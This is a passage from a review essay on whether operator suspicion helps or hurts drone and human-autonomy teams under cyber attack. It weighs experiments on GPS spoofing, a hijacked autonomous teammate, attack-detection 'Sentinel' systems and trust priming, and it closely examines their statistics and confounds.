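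Demir and colleagues left the hijacking out of their analysis because it happened only once. Other results from the same experiment show that crews did worse against the hijacking than against either kind of failure, and that as the missions went on, they overcame more automation failures but fewer autonomy failures. Growing trust in the pilot could explain that decline, since crews who had worked with it for hours might question it less.

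The hijacking result needs some caution because the final mission was also the busiest, with 20 targets instead of the usual 11 to 13. Crews may have missed the hijacking because they had less time to think about the pilot's messages. Putting the hijacking in an ordinary mission for half the crews would have helped separate how hard it was to notice from the effect of the workload.

Two crews' messages during that mission give some idea of what successful crews did. In one crew, everyone wrote more often during each problem, and the crew overcame all three, including the hijacking. In the other, the navigator took no part during the autonomy failure, and the crew overcame only the automation failure. The contrast fits the protective view, since a crew that questions odd messages should do better against a hijacked teammate. But two crews can only illustrate the idea, and people may write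 more because they are well organised rather than suspicious.

A later experiment is relevant to the overtrust explanation. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) gave each of 30 crews one of three kinds of training before missions with automation and autonomy failures. In coordination training, the pilot sent and requested information earlier than usual, and the researchers hoped the others would start doing the same. In trust calibration training, the pilot's behaviour lowered the crew's expectations of it, and the training encouraged them to keep working with it when something went wrong. The remaining crews received control training.

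Crews trained in coordination took photographs faster and overcame more autonomy failures. Crews trained in calibration kept a steadier level of trust in the pilot but performed no better than the control crews. If overtrust had been the main reason for poor performance, learning about the pilot's shortcomings should have helped. The result suggests that exchanging information better mattered more for these crews than lowering their expectations of the pilot.

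However, Johnson and colleagues intended calibration training to help crews expect mistakes without losing trust when they happened, not to make them suspicious. The failures in the experiment also represented faults rather than sabotage. With 30 crews divided among three kinds of training, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The habits taught in coordination training might also help against a hijacked pilot, because if the navigator tells everyone the destination early, the photographer can check the pilot's later messages against it.

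### Which attacks make people suspicious?

Suspicion can protect a mission from a cyber attack only if the attack arouses it. In *The Role of Human Operators' Suspicion in the Detection of Cyber Attacks*, Hirshfield, Bobko and colleagues (2015) grouped the cues that occur during different types of attack and linked these groups to how suspicious computer users became. They also linked suspicion to users' thoughts and emotions, and drew some first lessons for training.

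The paper describes suspicion as the "conduit" between normal work and the behaviour an attack calls for. On this account, a computer user who notices something odd has to become suspicious before taking steps such as running antivirus software or calling the IT department. A drone operator would similarly have to suspect an attack before leaving the mission to check the camera or call a cyber expert.

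The abstract presents this role as demonstrated, but the introduction calls it a hypothesis. The difference matters because linking types of attack to suspicion does not show that suspicious people then detect more attacks and react correctly. They might notice more odd behaviour but blame the wrong cause, or call for help so often that nobody takes them seriously.

If types of attack differ in how much suspicion they raise, an attacker can choose one that raises little. A slow drift with a normal-looking map gives operators far fewer cues than a drone that suddenly turns round. Suspicion would then protect least against the attacks that are hardest for a Sentinel to catch, unless operators had another reason to be suspicious, such as an intelligence report of spoofing in the area.

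Detection also depends on more than suspicion. In the Auburn University experiment with several drones, Stutts found that aviators and video gamers did about equally well and non-gamers did worst. Task load affected accuracy, and it depended on whether the operator actively controlled the drones or stood outside the control loop. He suggests that the results could inform debate over the US Navy's requirement that operators of its larger drones complete flight training in crewed aircraft.

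Zhu and colleagues also found that participants with more gaming experience made more correct decisions, though only two people in their sample played every day. Gamers may be used to watching several things on a screen at once, or may be quicker at matching a picture with a map. Neither experiment shows whether gamers were more suspicious. An air force that wants operators who catch attacks might therefore do better to test for these skills than to look for suspicious people.

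### Detection without suspicion

Looking for attacks was part of the Duke participants' task, and a message told them which drone to examine. They could have judged each message correctly as a routine check, without feeling particularly suspicious. The Arizona State and Auburn experiments also recorded how people dealt with problems, but reported no measure of state suspicion. These studies show that people can find false information, but not whether suspicion helped them find it.

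Elfar and colleagues take the idea of detection without suspicion further. Their system plans the drone's route over places where a location check is likely to work and tells the operator when to make one, so the operator doesn't have to notice anything odd first. It also limits the number of checks to avoid overloading the operator.

The chance that a check works depends on both where the drone really is and where the map shows it. If both places are stretches of farmland with one straight road, the operator will probably see no difference. To estimate these chances, the researchers showed people 100 pairs of locations and asked them to rate how similar each pair looked on a scale from 1 to 5. They combined the ratings with map features, such as road patterns and terrain, to predict whether an operator would judge a given pair correctly.

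The planning program models the mission as a game between the drone and an attacker. A spoofed drone would not have access to its true location, so the program must choose a route without that information. To do this, it computes the drone's moves first and adds the attacker's moves only when a location check is due.

If a plan like this catches most attacks, the operator could trust the drone between checks and still protect the mission. The checks would take time, as suspicious monitoring does, but planners could decide in advance how much. However, a trusting operator might become careless about the checks. Someone who has compared the map and camera fifty times without finding a difference may press "correct" after only a glance at the next picture.

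Defenders of suspicion can reasonably reply that, outside a laboratory, an operator may have neither a message naming the drone under attack nor a program that schedules checks, so something else has to prompt them to check. The student pilots had no such prompt. They had even answered questions about their understanding of GPS and its risks before flying, yet none of them appeared to think of spoofing first. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much a prompt helps, but the pilots' first explanations suggest that capable people won't necessarily recognise an attack when it happens.

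Defenders could add that the Duke participants probably were suspicious, at least mildly. Opening the camera to check whether an attacker has falsified the map comes close to the definition of state suspicion. But the researchers gave every participant the same instructions and did not measure how suspicious each became, so the results cannot show whether the more suspicious participants caught more attacks.

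To test whether suspicion itself protects the mission, researchers could expose operators to slow spoofing attacks that no aid reports, and warn only half of the operators that spoofing is possible. They would need to measure suspicion before and during the attacks, and record when each operator first opened the camera. A third group could follow scheduled checks without any warning. If this group caught as many attacks as the warned operators, scheduled checks would provide the protection that advocates attribute to suspicion.

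A timetable of checks covers only the deceptions its designers expected, though. Comparing the camera with the map can expose a false position, but not a false fuel reading or a hijacked teammate's message about the next target. An operator who suspects an attacker can look for other signs and change what they check. In the ground vehicle experiment, officers over-relied on the Sentinel in about a fifth of their responses to missed attacks, and Gay and colleagues warn against depending on a system to detect attacks. The same warning applies to an operator who completes every scheduled check and assumes nothing else can be wrong.

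## The case for suspicion that follows evidence and is quickly settled

A third view is that the team does best when operators become suspicious on good evidence and can settle the suspicion with a quick check. An operator who sees fields where the map shows a town should become suspicious, look for a landmark, and then either deal with the attack or go back to the mission. If this is right, the officers who responded slowly to missed attacks in the ground vehicle experiment had good reason to be suspicious but lacked a fast way to find out what was wrong.

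Gay and colleagues draw a similar lesson from that experiment, that engineers should design alerts so that operators can "quickly transition through state-suspicion to the most desirable decision". This is a recommendation rather than a finding, since the article's abstract reports no comparison between officers who could settle their doubts quickly and those who could not.

SERC's 2020 report on the University of Virginia's drone research says that simulator training should help operators maintain "an appropriate level of suspicion" throughout a mission, even when no alert has come. Taken literally, this conflicts with settling suspicion quickly, and few people could think actively about a possible attacker for hours. The two aims are compatible if operators routinely check independent evidence, such as the camera picture, and become suspicious only when something doesn't match.

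### Good evidence and fast decisions

A sign is good evidence of an attack if it is much more common during attacks than at other times. Suppose the picture shakes in 30 per cent of attacks and 25 per cent of normal flights. A shaking picture then multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.2. If a waypoint changes without a command in 60 per cent of attacks and 1 per cent of normal flights, such a change multiplies the odds by 60. Whether the resulting odds justify a check also depends on how rare attacks are.

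People adjust their interventions to what they see. In *Human Perceptions of Reliability of Autonomous Drone Systems Under Dynamic Disturbances*, participants watched an autonomous system and could trigger an emergency landing. The intensity of the disturbance significantly affected whether they intervened, though reaction times did not differ notably. But a visible disturbance can be a poor sign of an attack, and an operator who judged by it alone might land a healthy drone in a gust of wind or fail to land one that was being slowly spoofed.

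The evidence on whether speed helps is mixed. *Dynamical Analysis and Modeling of Team Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* (2020), a thesis with two experiments, examined how long teams took to reach their peak of reorganisation after a failure. Faster teams scored higher on one measure of performance and lower on another. This is only indirect evidence about settling suspicion, because a team can reorganise its work without finding out what went wrong.

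### How a Sentinel could help

A Sentinel could help operators both become suspicious and settle their suspicion. It would detect a possible attack, diagnose it, offer ways to recover, and let the operator test the result.

In AFCEA's *Cybersecurity for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Missions*, Barry Horowitz of the University of Virginia team illustrates detection with a camera that is commanded to point one way but points another. If the alert describes this inconsistency, the operator knows what to look at, whereas a plain warning light leaves the operator to search everywhere. If an alert prompts a wider search for information, as Gay and colleagues found, its contents could determine how long that search takes.

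The next step is to diagnose the attack. In SERC's 2018 plan for a drone experiment, the Sentinel identifies which subsystem the attacker has damaged. It also reports how many similar attacks have occurred, which may help the pilot judge what the enemy tends to do.

A more recent system, SHIELD, takes diagnosis further by using the type of attack to select a recovery strategy. According to Uncrewed Systems' *Cyber protection for UAVs*, it monitors signs that attackers find hard to manipulate, such as battery surges and overheating processors. In laboratory simulations that included real hardware, its researchers found that each attack left its own signature. Muneeba Asif, one of the researchers at Florida International University, argues in Heise's *SHIELD* that a defence that considers only the sensors will miss attacks elsewhere in the drone. An operator also needs to know whether a warning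 sign comes from an attack at all, because a processor can overheat when a fan fails.

#### Choosing a recovery

SERC's plan gives the pilot different options depending on the damage.

| What the attacker has damaged | Options for the pilot |
|---|---|
| Navigation | Replace the navigation module; as a precaution, also switch to a backup channel between navigation and flight control |
| Guidance | Reset the software and reload the original flight plan; load an alternative plan; steer by hand |
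| Any part | Land the drone; recover it; call in a new one; ignore the alert and continue; abort the mission |

The pilot may have to choose between a fast, partial repair and a slow, thorough one, based on the Sentinel's predictions of time and quality.

Suppose a drone has 40 minutes of flying time left. A quick reset takes 2 minutes and restores 70 per cent of its functions, while a replacement module takes 10 minutes and restores 95 per cent. If the drone's usefulness is proportional to its working functions, the reset gives the equivalent of 26.6 minutes at full capability (38 × 0.70) and the replacement gives 28.5 (30 × 0.95). With only 20 minutes left, the reset is better, at 12.6 minutes against 9.5.

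In general, if the faster option takes *t*₁ minutes and restores a share *q*₁ of the functions, and the slower option takes *t*₂ minutes and restores a larger share *q*₂, the slower option is better when the remaining time exceeds (*q*₂*t*₂ − *q*₁*t*₁)/(*q*₂ − *q*₁). This threshold is about 32 minutes in the example.

The margin of error in each prediction can change which option is better. With 40 minutes left, a replacement that might take 14 minutes instead of 10 could yield as little as 24.7 minutes, which is worse than the reset. The pilot may also have information that the Sentinel lacks. If the search needs only the camera and the reset restores it, the other missing functions hardly matter. SERC gives such knowledge of the battlefield as a reason to keep a person involved in recovery.

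#### Testing the repair

SERC expects the optional test of a repair to make the pilot more confident, but the added confidence is useful only if the test tends to fail when the repair has failed.

Suppose 80 out of 100 repairs work. A good test passes 95 per cent of the working repairs and 20 per cent of the failed ones, so 76 working repairs and 4 failed ones pass. A pilot who sees a pass can be 95 per cent sure that the repair worked. If the test reads a display that the attacker has falsified, failed repairs may pass as often as working ones. In that case the pilot should still be only 80 per cent sure, but will probably feel much more certain.

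An independent test therefore has to use information the attacker doesn't control, such as a landmark in the camera picture or, if the attacker may have altered that too, the view from a second drone.

Test tasks with known answers might also expose a compromised team member. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found that they did so in a computer simulation of vehicles, an AI agent and a human analyst. No people took part, and trials with human operators are still to come.

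#### Protecting the Sentinel

The operator also needs a reason to believe the Sentinel. According to AFCEA's article, the prototype used computer boards from three manufacturers, with three operating systems and three versions of the monitoring software. A corrupted copy could be found by comparing their outputs, then removed. Control also switched between the three at random every few seconds, so an attacker would struggle to know which one to target. Each attack-detection function needed only 300 to 500 lines of code, which made the software easier to manage than the much larger programs it protected.

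If each copy had an independent 5 per cent chance of being corrupted, the chance that at least two were corrupted at once would be about 0.7 per cent. This arrangement gives less protection against false sensor data, because if all three copies receive the same false readings, they can agree on the wrong answer. The operator will still need the camera in that case.

### The tabletop experiments at Creech

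Researchers from the University of Virginia and the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, presented these ideas to active military drone pilots at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. In tabletop simulations, the pilots dealt with attacks like those in the Georgia flight tests. A protection system detected the attacks and suggested repairs, such as resetting a waypoint or switching from satellite to inertial navigation. Inertial navigation, which calculates the drone's position from its own motion, is less accurate, but the pilots could rely on it more because it doesn't need satellite signals.

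The pilots found the detection useful, though some wanted to be able to reach a cyber expert or worried that the Sentinel itself might be under attack. AFCEA's article adds that one pilot, to the researchers' surprise, would still have ended the mission after the system responded, because other parts of the attack might be yet to come.

This pilot's concern is a problem for the idea of settling suspicion quickly. A pilot can confirm within a minute that a waypoint is correct, but not that the drone is free of malicious software. Ending the mission might be sensible if the drone could do serious damage, or wasteful if it could finish safely with inertial navigation and frequent camera checks. The pilot only has to decide whether it is safe enough to continue with the next part of the mission, not settle every question about the attack.

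An expert could help with questions that no quick test can answer, but calling one would take time, and someone would have to be available. The pilot could also decide in advance which signs should prompt a call.

These reactions show what worried some working pilots, but not whether settling suspicion quickly improves performance, since the article reports individual pilots' remarks and gives no scores for their decisions. Horowitz, who helped develop the Sentinel, concludes that pilots need training for rare attacks that require confident decisions.

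### The drone surveillance experiment

The Virginia team's next experiment was the drone search for wounded troops described earlier, with altered waypoints and a falsified display. It looked more like a test of the third view. SERC's 2018 slides set out 12 scenarios that varied ten factors:

- whether the terrain was open or shielded
- whether home was near or distant
- whether there were many or few possible casualties
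- how much of the area the pilot had already searched
- whether the Sentinel provided a history of attacks
- whether it reported local or global damage
- whether an attack occurred
- whether the Sentinel gave an alert
- whether there were one or two drones
- whether battery power was high or low

Testing every combination of factors would have taken 1,024 scenarios, so the researchers chose a Plackett-Burman design, which estimates the effects of many factors from a few trials. Their design used 12 scenarios and, for each factor, compared the six at one level with the six at the other. They planned this first phase to identify which factors mattered before a second phase.

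The plan was poorly suited to testing whether pilots benefit from following alerts. Three scenarios had an attack with an alert, three had an attack without an alert, three had an alert without an attack, and three had neither. An attack was therefore just as likely when the Sentinel gave no alert as when it gave one. Someone who worked this out would have had no reason to pay attention to alerts, although other signs might still have been useful.

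The Sentinel's mistakes also tended to coincide with other difficulties. Of the six scenarios in which it was wrong, four had low battery power and four had two drones. Among the six in which it was right, each of these difficulties appeared in two. If pilots performed worse when the Sentinel was wrong, low power or having more to supervise could have been part of the reason. With so few scenarios, it would be hard to separate these explanations.

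According to SERC's 2020 abstract, the researchers recruited pilots at the Air Force Institute of Technology and tested which recovery solutions the pilots chose and how they confirmed them. After each scenario, the pilots answered an online survey about their reasoning, trade-offs and confidence.

The hypothesis that a pilot and a Sentinel together choose better solutions than either alone remains a prediction, because the abstract gives no scores to test it. According to the abstract, the project will show that the team's superiority "will be guaranteed" if the system knows the operator's attitude to risk, but one experiment could hardly guarantee that.

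Even a clear win for the team would not show that suspicion had helped, since the Sentinel's good options might have improved the pilots' performance whether or not they were suspicious. The 2018 plan included propensity to trust or suspicion among the personal characteristics to measure, but the survey topics in the 2020 abstract do not include state suspicion. Researchers would need to measure state suspicion before and after each check to find out whether the check settled it and whether that improved the decision.

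### Displays that show the machine's reasoning

An operator might settle a doubt faster if the vehicle's display explained what the vehicle was doing. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested this at the US Army Research Laboratory. Forty-five college students monitored a simulated ground robot accompanying soldiers. One group saw only the robot's current status. Another also saw which parts of the terrain helped or hindered it, which explained its actions. A third group also saw its projected future state and how uncertain that projection was.

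The researchers expected each extra layer of information to improve students' understanding of the situation, but answers to questions about it did not differ significantly between groups. Workload did not differ significantly either. On one of three trust questionnaires, only the group that saw status and reasoning gave higher ratings after the experiment than before it. Boyce and colleagues conclude that such displays could improve soldiers' trust and awareness, but their results give little support for the claim about awareness.

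The trust result is also weaker than it looks, because the third group saw the same reasoning plus more information and its trust did not rise. Seeing the uncertainty may have made those students more cautious, but the difference could also have come from chance, since each group had about 15 students if the groups were equal in size.

Greater trust would be useful only if the robot were trustworthy. On the third view, trust should fall when an attacker has taken over the robot, but this experiment included no attack. Explanations might help an operator notice a problem, for example when the display marks a road as blocked but the camera shows it clear. But an attacker who controls the robot may be able to make its false explanations look sensible. A fair test would show students the same displays for a healthy robot and a compromised one, then compare how well they told the two apart.

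### Training people to recognise attacks

Training could teach operators which signs deserve attention and which checks can explain them. SERC reports that operators without an orientation responded too slowly and chose solutions unreliably, and Alshammari also concluded that operators need training.

According to SERC's 2020 abstract, this training is difficult to design because attacks are rare and vary so much that there is no clear list of problems and matching solutions. Military cybersecurity training usually teaches fixed procedures and rules, but operators who memorise the signs of known attacks might miss a new one. SERC proposes simulators in which operators can experience many kinds of attack and see the advantages and disadvantages of each recovery without risking a real mission.

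Operators should probably practise with harmless faults as well. If every odd picture in the simulator comes from an attacker, they may learn to blame attackers for a fault such as a crooked camera. They would need to see both kinds of problem, choose a check that tells the two apart, and learn whether they were right. A simulator that includes attacks in half of its missions could also teach operators to expect far more attacks than they will meet at work.

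The best controlled evidence is the Arizona State experiment described earlier, in which coordination training helped drone crews more than trust calibration training did. On the third view, this result is a reason to teach operators what to ask and when, although the failures tested were faults rather than attacks.

SERC also warns that performance in a simulator may not carry over to real ground control stations, partly because the simulator may be less immersive or complex. Trainers could test this by staging a harmless attack weeks after the training, during an exercise at the operators' normal stations. They would need a control group with the same flying experience but no training in attacks.

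### Selecting people by suspicion propensity

An air force could also look for people who tend to become suspicious. Strang studied the Suspicion Propensity Index because the US Air Force was losing many cyber trainees and wanted an entrance examination. The link described earlier between the index and written cyber mission scores gives limited support for such a test. The experienced operators averaged 22.8 years in the field, so their scores are weak evidence of how the test would work on new recruits.

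Strang describes better evidence for the tests the Air Force already uses. In a 2013 study by Carretta, 139 students took two selection tests before training to fly remotely piloted aircraft. Their scores correlated at .38 and .48 with completing the training, which correspond to about 14 and 23 per cent of the variation in completion. To justify adding the suspicion index, researchers would have to give it to drone trainees in advance and show that combining it with the existing tests predicts performance better than those tests do alone.

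The index also measures how readily people become suspicious, while the third view requires suspicion that depends on evidence. Suppose Ann becomes suspicious in 8 of 10 attacks and 1 of 10 normal flights, and Ben in 9 of 10 attacks and 6 of 10 normal flights. Ben would probably score higher on the index, although Ann is much better at telling attacks from normal flights. A selection test for operators should therefore include normal flights and score people on how much more often they become suspicious during attacks.

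### Can "the right amount" of suspicion be tested?

Critics can object that this view explains any result. Supporters can say that the level of suspicion was right if the operator catches an attack, too high if the operator wastes ten minutes on a healthy drone, and too low if the operator misses an attack. SERC's phrase "an appropriate level of suspicion" has this problem because it gives no way to tell what is appropriate before the outcome is known. "Good evidence" and "quickly settled" can have the same problem.

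Supporters can answer by defining their terms in advance, so that the view makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. For instance, researchers could count a visible mismatch between map and camera as good evidence, and define a quick check as comparing one landmark within 30 seconds. They could then judge the team by whether it made the right decision and how much search time it lost.

| Situation | What the third view predicts | What would count against it |
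|---|---|---|
| Good evidence and a quick check available | Suspicious operators decide better and lose little time | They decide no better, or the delay outweighs the benefit |
| Good evidence but no quick check | Suspicion helps less because doubts last longer | Suspicion helps just as much without the check |
| No good evidence | Suspicion costs time and does not improve decisions | Suspicious operators still do better overall |

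The third row distinguishes this view from the claim that suspicion protects the mission even when nothing looks wrong, and the first row distinguishes it from the claim that suspicion generally harms the team. Researchers would still need to vary suspicion independently of the scenario's difficulty, because operators may both settle their suspicion sooner and handle the attack more easily when the attack is a simple one.

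If the predictions failed, supporters might say that 30 seconds was the wrong limit and that 60 would have worked. Researchers could allow for this by trying several limits with one group of operators, choosing the best, and then testing only that limit on a new group.

The ground vehicle experiment did not set such limits. Supporters can point out that false alarms caused little suspicion and led to good decisions, while officers facing missed attacks became suspicious and struggled to resolve their suspicion. But this explanation came after the results, and the other two views can also explain much of the pattern.

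## Does suspicion lower performance, or do hard situations cause both?

The strongest evidence that suspicion harms the team is a correlation from the ground vehicle experiment, where more suspicion went with worse performance. But hidden attacks could confound this correlation, because they can make an operator suspicious and also be hard to deal with. Suspicion and poor performance would then go together even if suspicion did no harm.

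Suppose operators complete 100 hard trials and 100 easy ones. They are suspicious in 80 of the hard trials and 20 of the easy ones. They respond correctly in 60 per cent of the hard trials and 95 per cent of the easy ones, whether or not they are suspicious.

| | Suspicious | Not suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Hard trials | 48 of 80 correct (60%) | 12 of 20 correct (60%) |
| Easy trials | 19 of 20 correct (95%) | 76 of 80 correct (95%) |
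| All trials | 67 of 100 correct (67%) | 88 of 100 correct (88%) |

Suspicion has no effect in this example, but anyone who saw only the bottom row would think it lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points. The correlation between suspicion and success is -.25, which would easily be statistically significant with 200 independent trials. A significance test can show that a correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but not what caused it.

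The false gap equals (*e* − *h*)(*s* − *u*), where *e* and *h* are the success rates in easy and hard trials, and *s* and *u* are the shares of suspicious and unsuspicious responses that come from hard trials. In the example, the gap is (0.95 − 0.60) × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.21.

Confounding can even hide a benefit of suspicion. If suspicion raised accuracy on hard trials from 55 to 65 per cent, suspicious operators would still score 71 per cent overall, compared with 87 per cent for the others.

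### What the ground vehicle correlation compares

This kind of confounding requires scenarios that differ in both how much suspicion they cause and how difficult they are. In the ground vehicle experiment, suspicion depended on the scenario, and missed attacks were probably harder than false alarms.

In the dissertation, Gay and colleagues write that the design of the human-machine team (HMT) can influence suspicion, "which in turn, influences HMT performance." The evidence that design influences suspicion is good, because the researchers decided which scenarios had attacks and alerts. The claim that suspicion influences performance depends on the correlation, since they did not decide which officers would be suspicious.

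The abstract of the 2019 article by Gay and colleagues omits three details needed to interpret the correlation: whether the analysis compared officers within the same scenario, whether it accounted for each officer responding several times, and whether officers rated their suspicion before or after they responded.

If the researchers pooled every response, differences in difficulty between scenarios could produce the correlation, as in the invented example. If they averaged each officer's scores over the same eight scenarios, difficulty could not explain the correlation, but differences between officers could, such as how much they knew about cyber-attacks.

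A better analysis would adjust for differences between officers and between scenarios. Suppose an officer's average suspicion rating is 3, and a scenario raises ratings by 1 point on average. Her expected rating there is 4, so if she gives a 6, she is 2 points more suspicious than expected. The researchers could do the same calculation for performance and check whether officers did worse than expected when they were more suspicious than expected. Some confounding could remain, because an officer who overlooks the one useful clue may be both more puzzled and more likely to be wrong.

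If 32 officers each responded to eight scenarios, the 256 responses also give a less certain estimate of the correlation between suspicion and performance than responses from 256 different people would. They are equivalent to roughly 256/(1 + 7*ab*) independent responses, where *a* and *b* are the shares of the variation in suspicion and performance, respectively, that come from lasting differences between officers. With *a* = .5 and *b* = .3, that is about 125, so the correlation would have to reach about .18 to be significant, rather than .12 if all 256 were independent.

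The timing of the ratings matters because a response can influence the suspicion an officer reports afterwards. People are often less sure of themselves when they are wrong, so an officer who chose badly might agree more with the items about uncertainty, even without learning the outcome. An officer who took a long time also had more time to notice something odd. In both cases, the correlation would partly reflect the effect of performance on suspicion.

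Asking officers about their suspicion before they respond avoids this problem, but the question itself might make them suspicious. The difficulty of the scenario could also still explain both the suspicion and the lower performance.

### Does suspicion work through response time?

The dissertation suggests that suspicion might affect performance by changing how long an operator takes to respond, a pattern researchers call mediation. If each extra point of suspicion added 5 seconds to response time, and each extra second lowered decision quality by 0.2 points, then each extra point of suspicion would lower decision quality by 1 point through response time (5 × 0.2). This calculation is valid only if both numbers are causal effects, not just correlations.

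The 2019 performance measure can't test this because it includes response time, so a suspicious officer could score lower just for taking longer. A test of mediation needs an outcome that doesn't include response time, such as decision quality or whether the truck reached the right place.

In the 2017 version, Gay and colleagues scored response quality, which is closer to what such a test needs. The score correlated strongly with response time, but a hard scenario could have made officers both slow and wrong.

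Researchers could avoid this problem by fixing the response time, making some operators answer after exactly 20 seconds and others after 60 while the vehicle keeps moving. If suspicion lowers performance only by delaying answers, suspicious and unsuspicious operators should do equally well when they answer at the same time. If the suspicious operators still did worse, something else would be responsible, such as worry distracting them from the camera picture.

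To find out whether suspicion slows operators down, the researchers would also have to choose some of them at random and make them suspicious. Accounts of the ground vehicle experiment differ even on whether the more suspicious officers were slower or faster.

Suspicion may also both hurt and help performance, by delaying the team and by improving its checking. If the delay lowered a team's score by 4 points but better checking raised it by 6, the team would gain 2 points overall. A study that measured only the delay would find real harm, but advice based on that finding alone would be wrong.

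### Changing trust at random

If researchers choose at random which operators to make suspicious, those operators should face difficult scenarios no more often than the rest. The closest experiment changed operators' trust rather than their suspicion. In *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) primed people to trust an automatic scheduler more or less before they supervised several vehicles. Among people who often played video games, those primed to trust it less performed 10 per cent better than those primed to trust it more.

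*Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) describes what appears to be the same experiment in much more detail. The participants were 48 students and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each flew two 20-minute missions with four simulated vehicles, searching an area for moving targets, tracking them, and destroying hostile ones when the rules allowed. The scheduler assigned the vehicles to tasks. Participants could ask it for a new plan or create search tasks to send vehicles to neglected areas, but could not assign a vehicle directly.

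After training, Clare gave a third of the participants six quotations from earlier users praising the scheduler as fast and smart. Another third read six complaints, for example that it made poor decisions, and the rest read nothing. Participants rated their trust every two minutes during the missions.

During the missions, trust was 24.2 per cent higher among people who had read praise than among those who had read criticism, but a trust questionnaire at the end of the experiment showed no significant difference between the groups. The critical quotations did not lower trust significantly compared with reading nothing, so the experiment mostly compares raised trust with ordinary trust and shows little about what happens when trust falls.

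Clare's computer model of how operators work with the scheduler predicted that criticism would increase the area searched from 62.7 to 68.6 per cent. In the experiment, the quotations made no significant difference to the area searched across all participants (*p* = .984).

#### Gamers and other participants

The improvement appeared only among the 18 participants who played video games at least weekly. Gamers who had read criticism searched 66.0 per cent of the area, compared with 59.6 per cent for gamers who had read praise. They asked for new plans more often, spent less time studying each plan, and created more search tasks. Among the other 30 participants, the quotations changed reported trust but had no significant effect on behaviour or performance.

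Clare suggests that gamers tend to trust automation too much, and that criticism brought their trust closer to the level the scheduler's performance warranted. People could improve on the scheduler's plans, since the vehicles searched 56.2 per cent of the area when a person only followed its recommendations, while participants averaged 63.0 per cent. With a scheduler that people could rarely improve on, more interventions might have made the result worse.

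But only five of these gamers had read criticism and six had read praise, and the difference was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level (*p* = .086). If their 22 missions are treated as independent, the figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 percentage point to a gain of about 14, but each person flew two missions, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The difference became significant (*p* = .046) when Clare compared only gamers who had seen an easy performance target on a chart, which left four people in each group. Because this result depends on narrowing the sample twice, it needs repeating before anyone uses it to train operators.

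The 2015 abstract concludes that priming had a "substantial impact on system performance". That overstates the results in the thesis, where the main measure did not change for participants as a whole.

#### Mistaken strikes

Criticism may also have done harm. In 14 of the 96 missions, participants destroyed a target they should have left alone. People who had read criticism flew 11 of those 14 missions, which was 34 per cent of their group's missions, compared with 5 per cent in the other two groups combined. The 11 missions could have come from as few as six people.

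People who had read criticism also took 61 and 46 per cent longer to answer two chat questions during the mission than those who had read praise, though they were not significantly slower on three other secondary tasks. Clare thinks they may have had less attention to spare and so missed or misunderstood the rules about when to fire. This resembles the argument that suspicion uses up attention, but people who had read criticism had no less trust than those who had read nothing, so something else, such as frustration after reading complaints, may have caused the mistakes.

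#### When correlation and random assignment disagree

Clare also compared the missions that covered the most and least ground. People in the best missions started with less trust in the scheduler and kept it steady, while those in the worst started with more and lowered it as they went. Clare takes this as support for the idea that people do better when they settle on the right level of trust early.

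Participants randomly assigned to read praise of the scheduler trusted it more than the others did but searched about as much of the area. One possible explanation for the link between lower trust and better results is that skilled participants both noticed the scheduler's weaknesses sooner and directed the search better. The priming may also have been too weak or too brief to affect the search. Either way, the correlation is a poor guide to what would happen if trainers lowered everyone's trust.

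#### Other attempts to change trust

Clare summarises earlier experiments in which the description of an aid's past errors affected how much people relied on it. Some were told that the aid usually made about half as many errors as most participants, and others were told that it made about ten errors in 200 trials. In another experiment, people who had seen positive images of automation identified targets faster and more accurately with an aid's help. That aid was always right, so greater trust could only help. Participants in these experiments had a single task, but an operator with several drones has other work to do.

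Trust can change without much change in performance. In an experiment reported in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), 161 students supervised four drones that labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy. The students could accept a label without looking at a photograph, or look at one for up to 2.5 seconds before deciding. For some students, one drone was right 70 per cent of the time and the other three were always right. Some also learned each drone's accuracy in advance and received feedback after every decision.

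With this information, students' trust ratings better matched each drone's accuracy. Without it, they rated all four drones about the same and checked them about equally often. But when one drone was unreliable, the informed students performed only slightly better than the uninformed ones, and Shaw concludes that the better-matched trust did not lead to better performance. The report doesn't specify whether the researchers assigned students to the conditions at random. Besides changing trust, the information told students which drone to check, which makes the small gain in performance more surprising.

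### Why lower trust is only a partial substitute for suspicion

An operator who trusts a scheduler less may intervene more often without wondering whether anyone has tampered with it. The critical quotations in Clare's experiment complained about competence, citing poor decisions and limited control, and gave participants no reason to suspect malintent. They may even have reduced uncertainty, because a system's faults seem well established when six people complain about it.

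The missions also contained no attack for a suspicious operator to discover. The scheduler had the same weaknesses throughout, and the vehicles' sensors never missed a target or reported one that wasn't there. An operator who suspected a hacker would have wasted time checking, while one who merely thought the scheduler was mediocre could improve its plans at once. In a real attack, a suspicious operator might discover that the map was false, whereas an operator with low trust might only keep giving the drone orders based on it.

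We can therefore learn more from these experiments about delegation than about the search for an attacker. They show that researchers can change an operator's attitude and that the results may depend on who the operator is and how good the machine is. They can't show whether suspicion would have made the officers in the ground vehicle experiment perform better or worse.

### An experiment that could settle the question

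To isolate the effect of suspicion, researchers would need to vary it at random while keeping the missions the same. SERC's 2018 plan is a useful starting point because it includes scenarios with and without attacks, and with and without alerts. Some of its ten factors could change a pilot's suspicion, such as whether an attack occurs or whether the Sentinel provides a history of similar attacks. But an attack also makes the mission harder, and the history gives the pilot useful information, so varying either one would change more than suspicion.

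One way to isolate it would be to extend the earlier idea of warning only some operators about spoofing, by giving three different briefings before identical missions:

| Briefing, assigned at random | What it should change |
|---|---|
| An enemy has been sending false satellite signals in the area, and nobody knows whether this drone is affected | Uncertainty and perceived malintent |
| Some receivers have a fault that gives false positions, and nobody knows whether this drone is affected | Uncertainty only |
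| A routine weather report of the same length | Neither |

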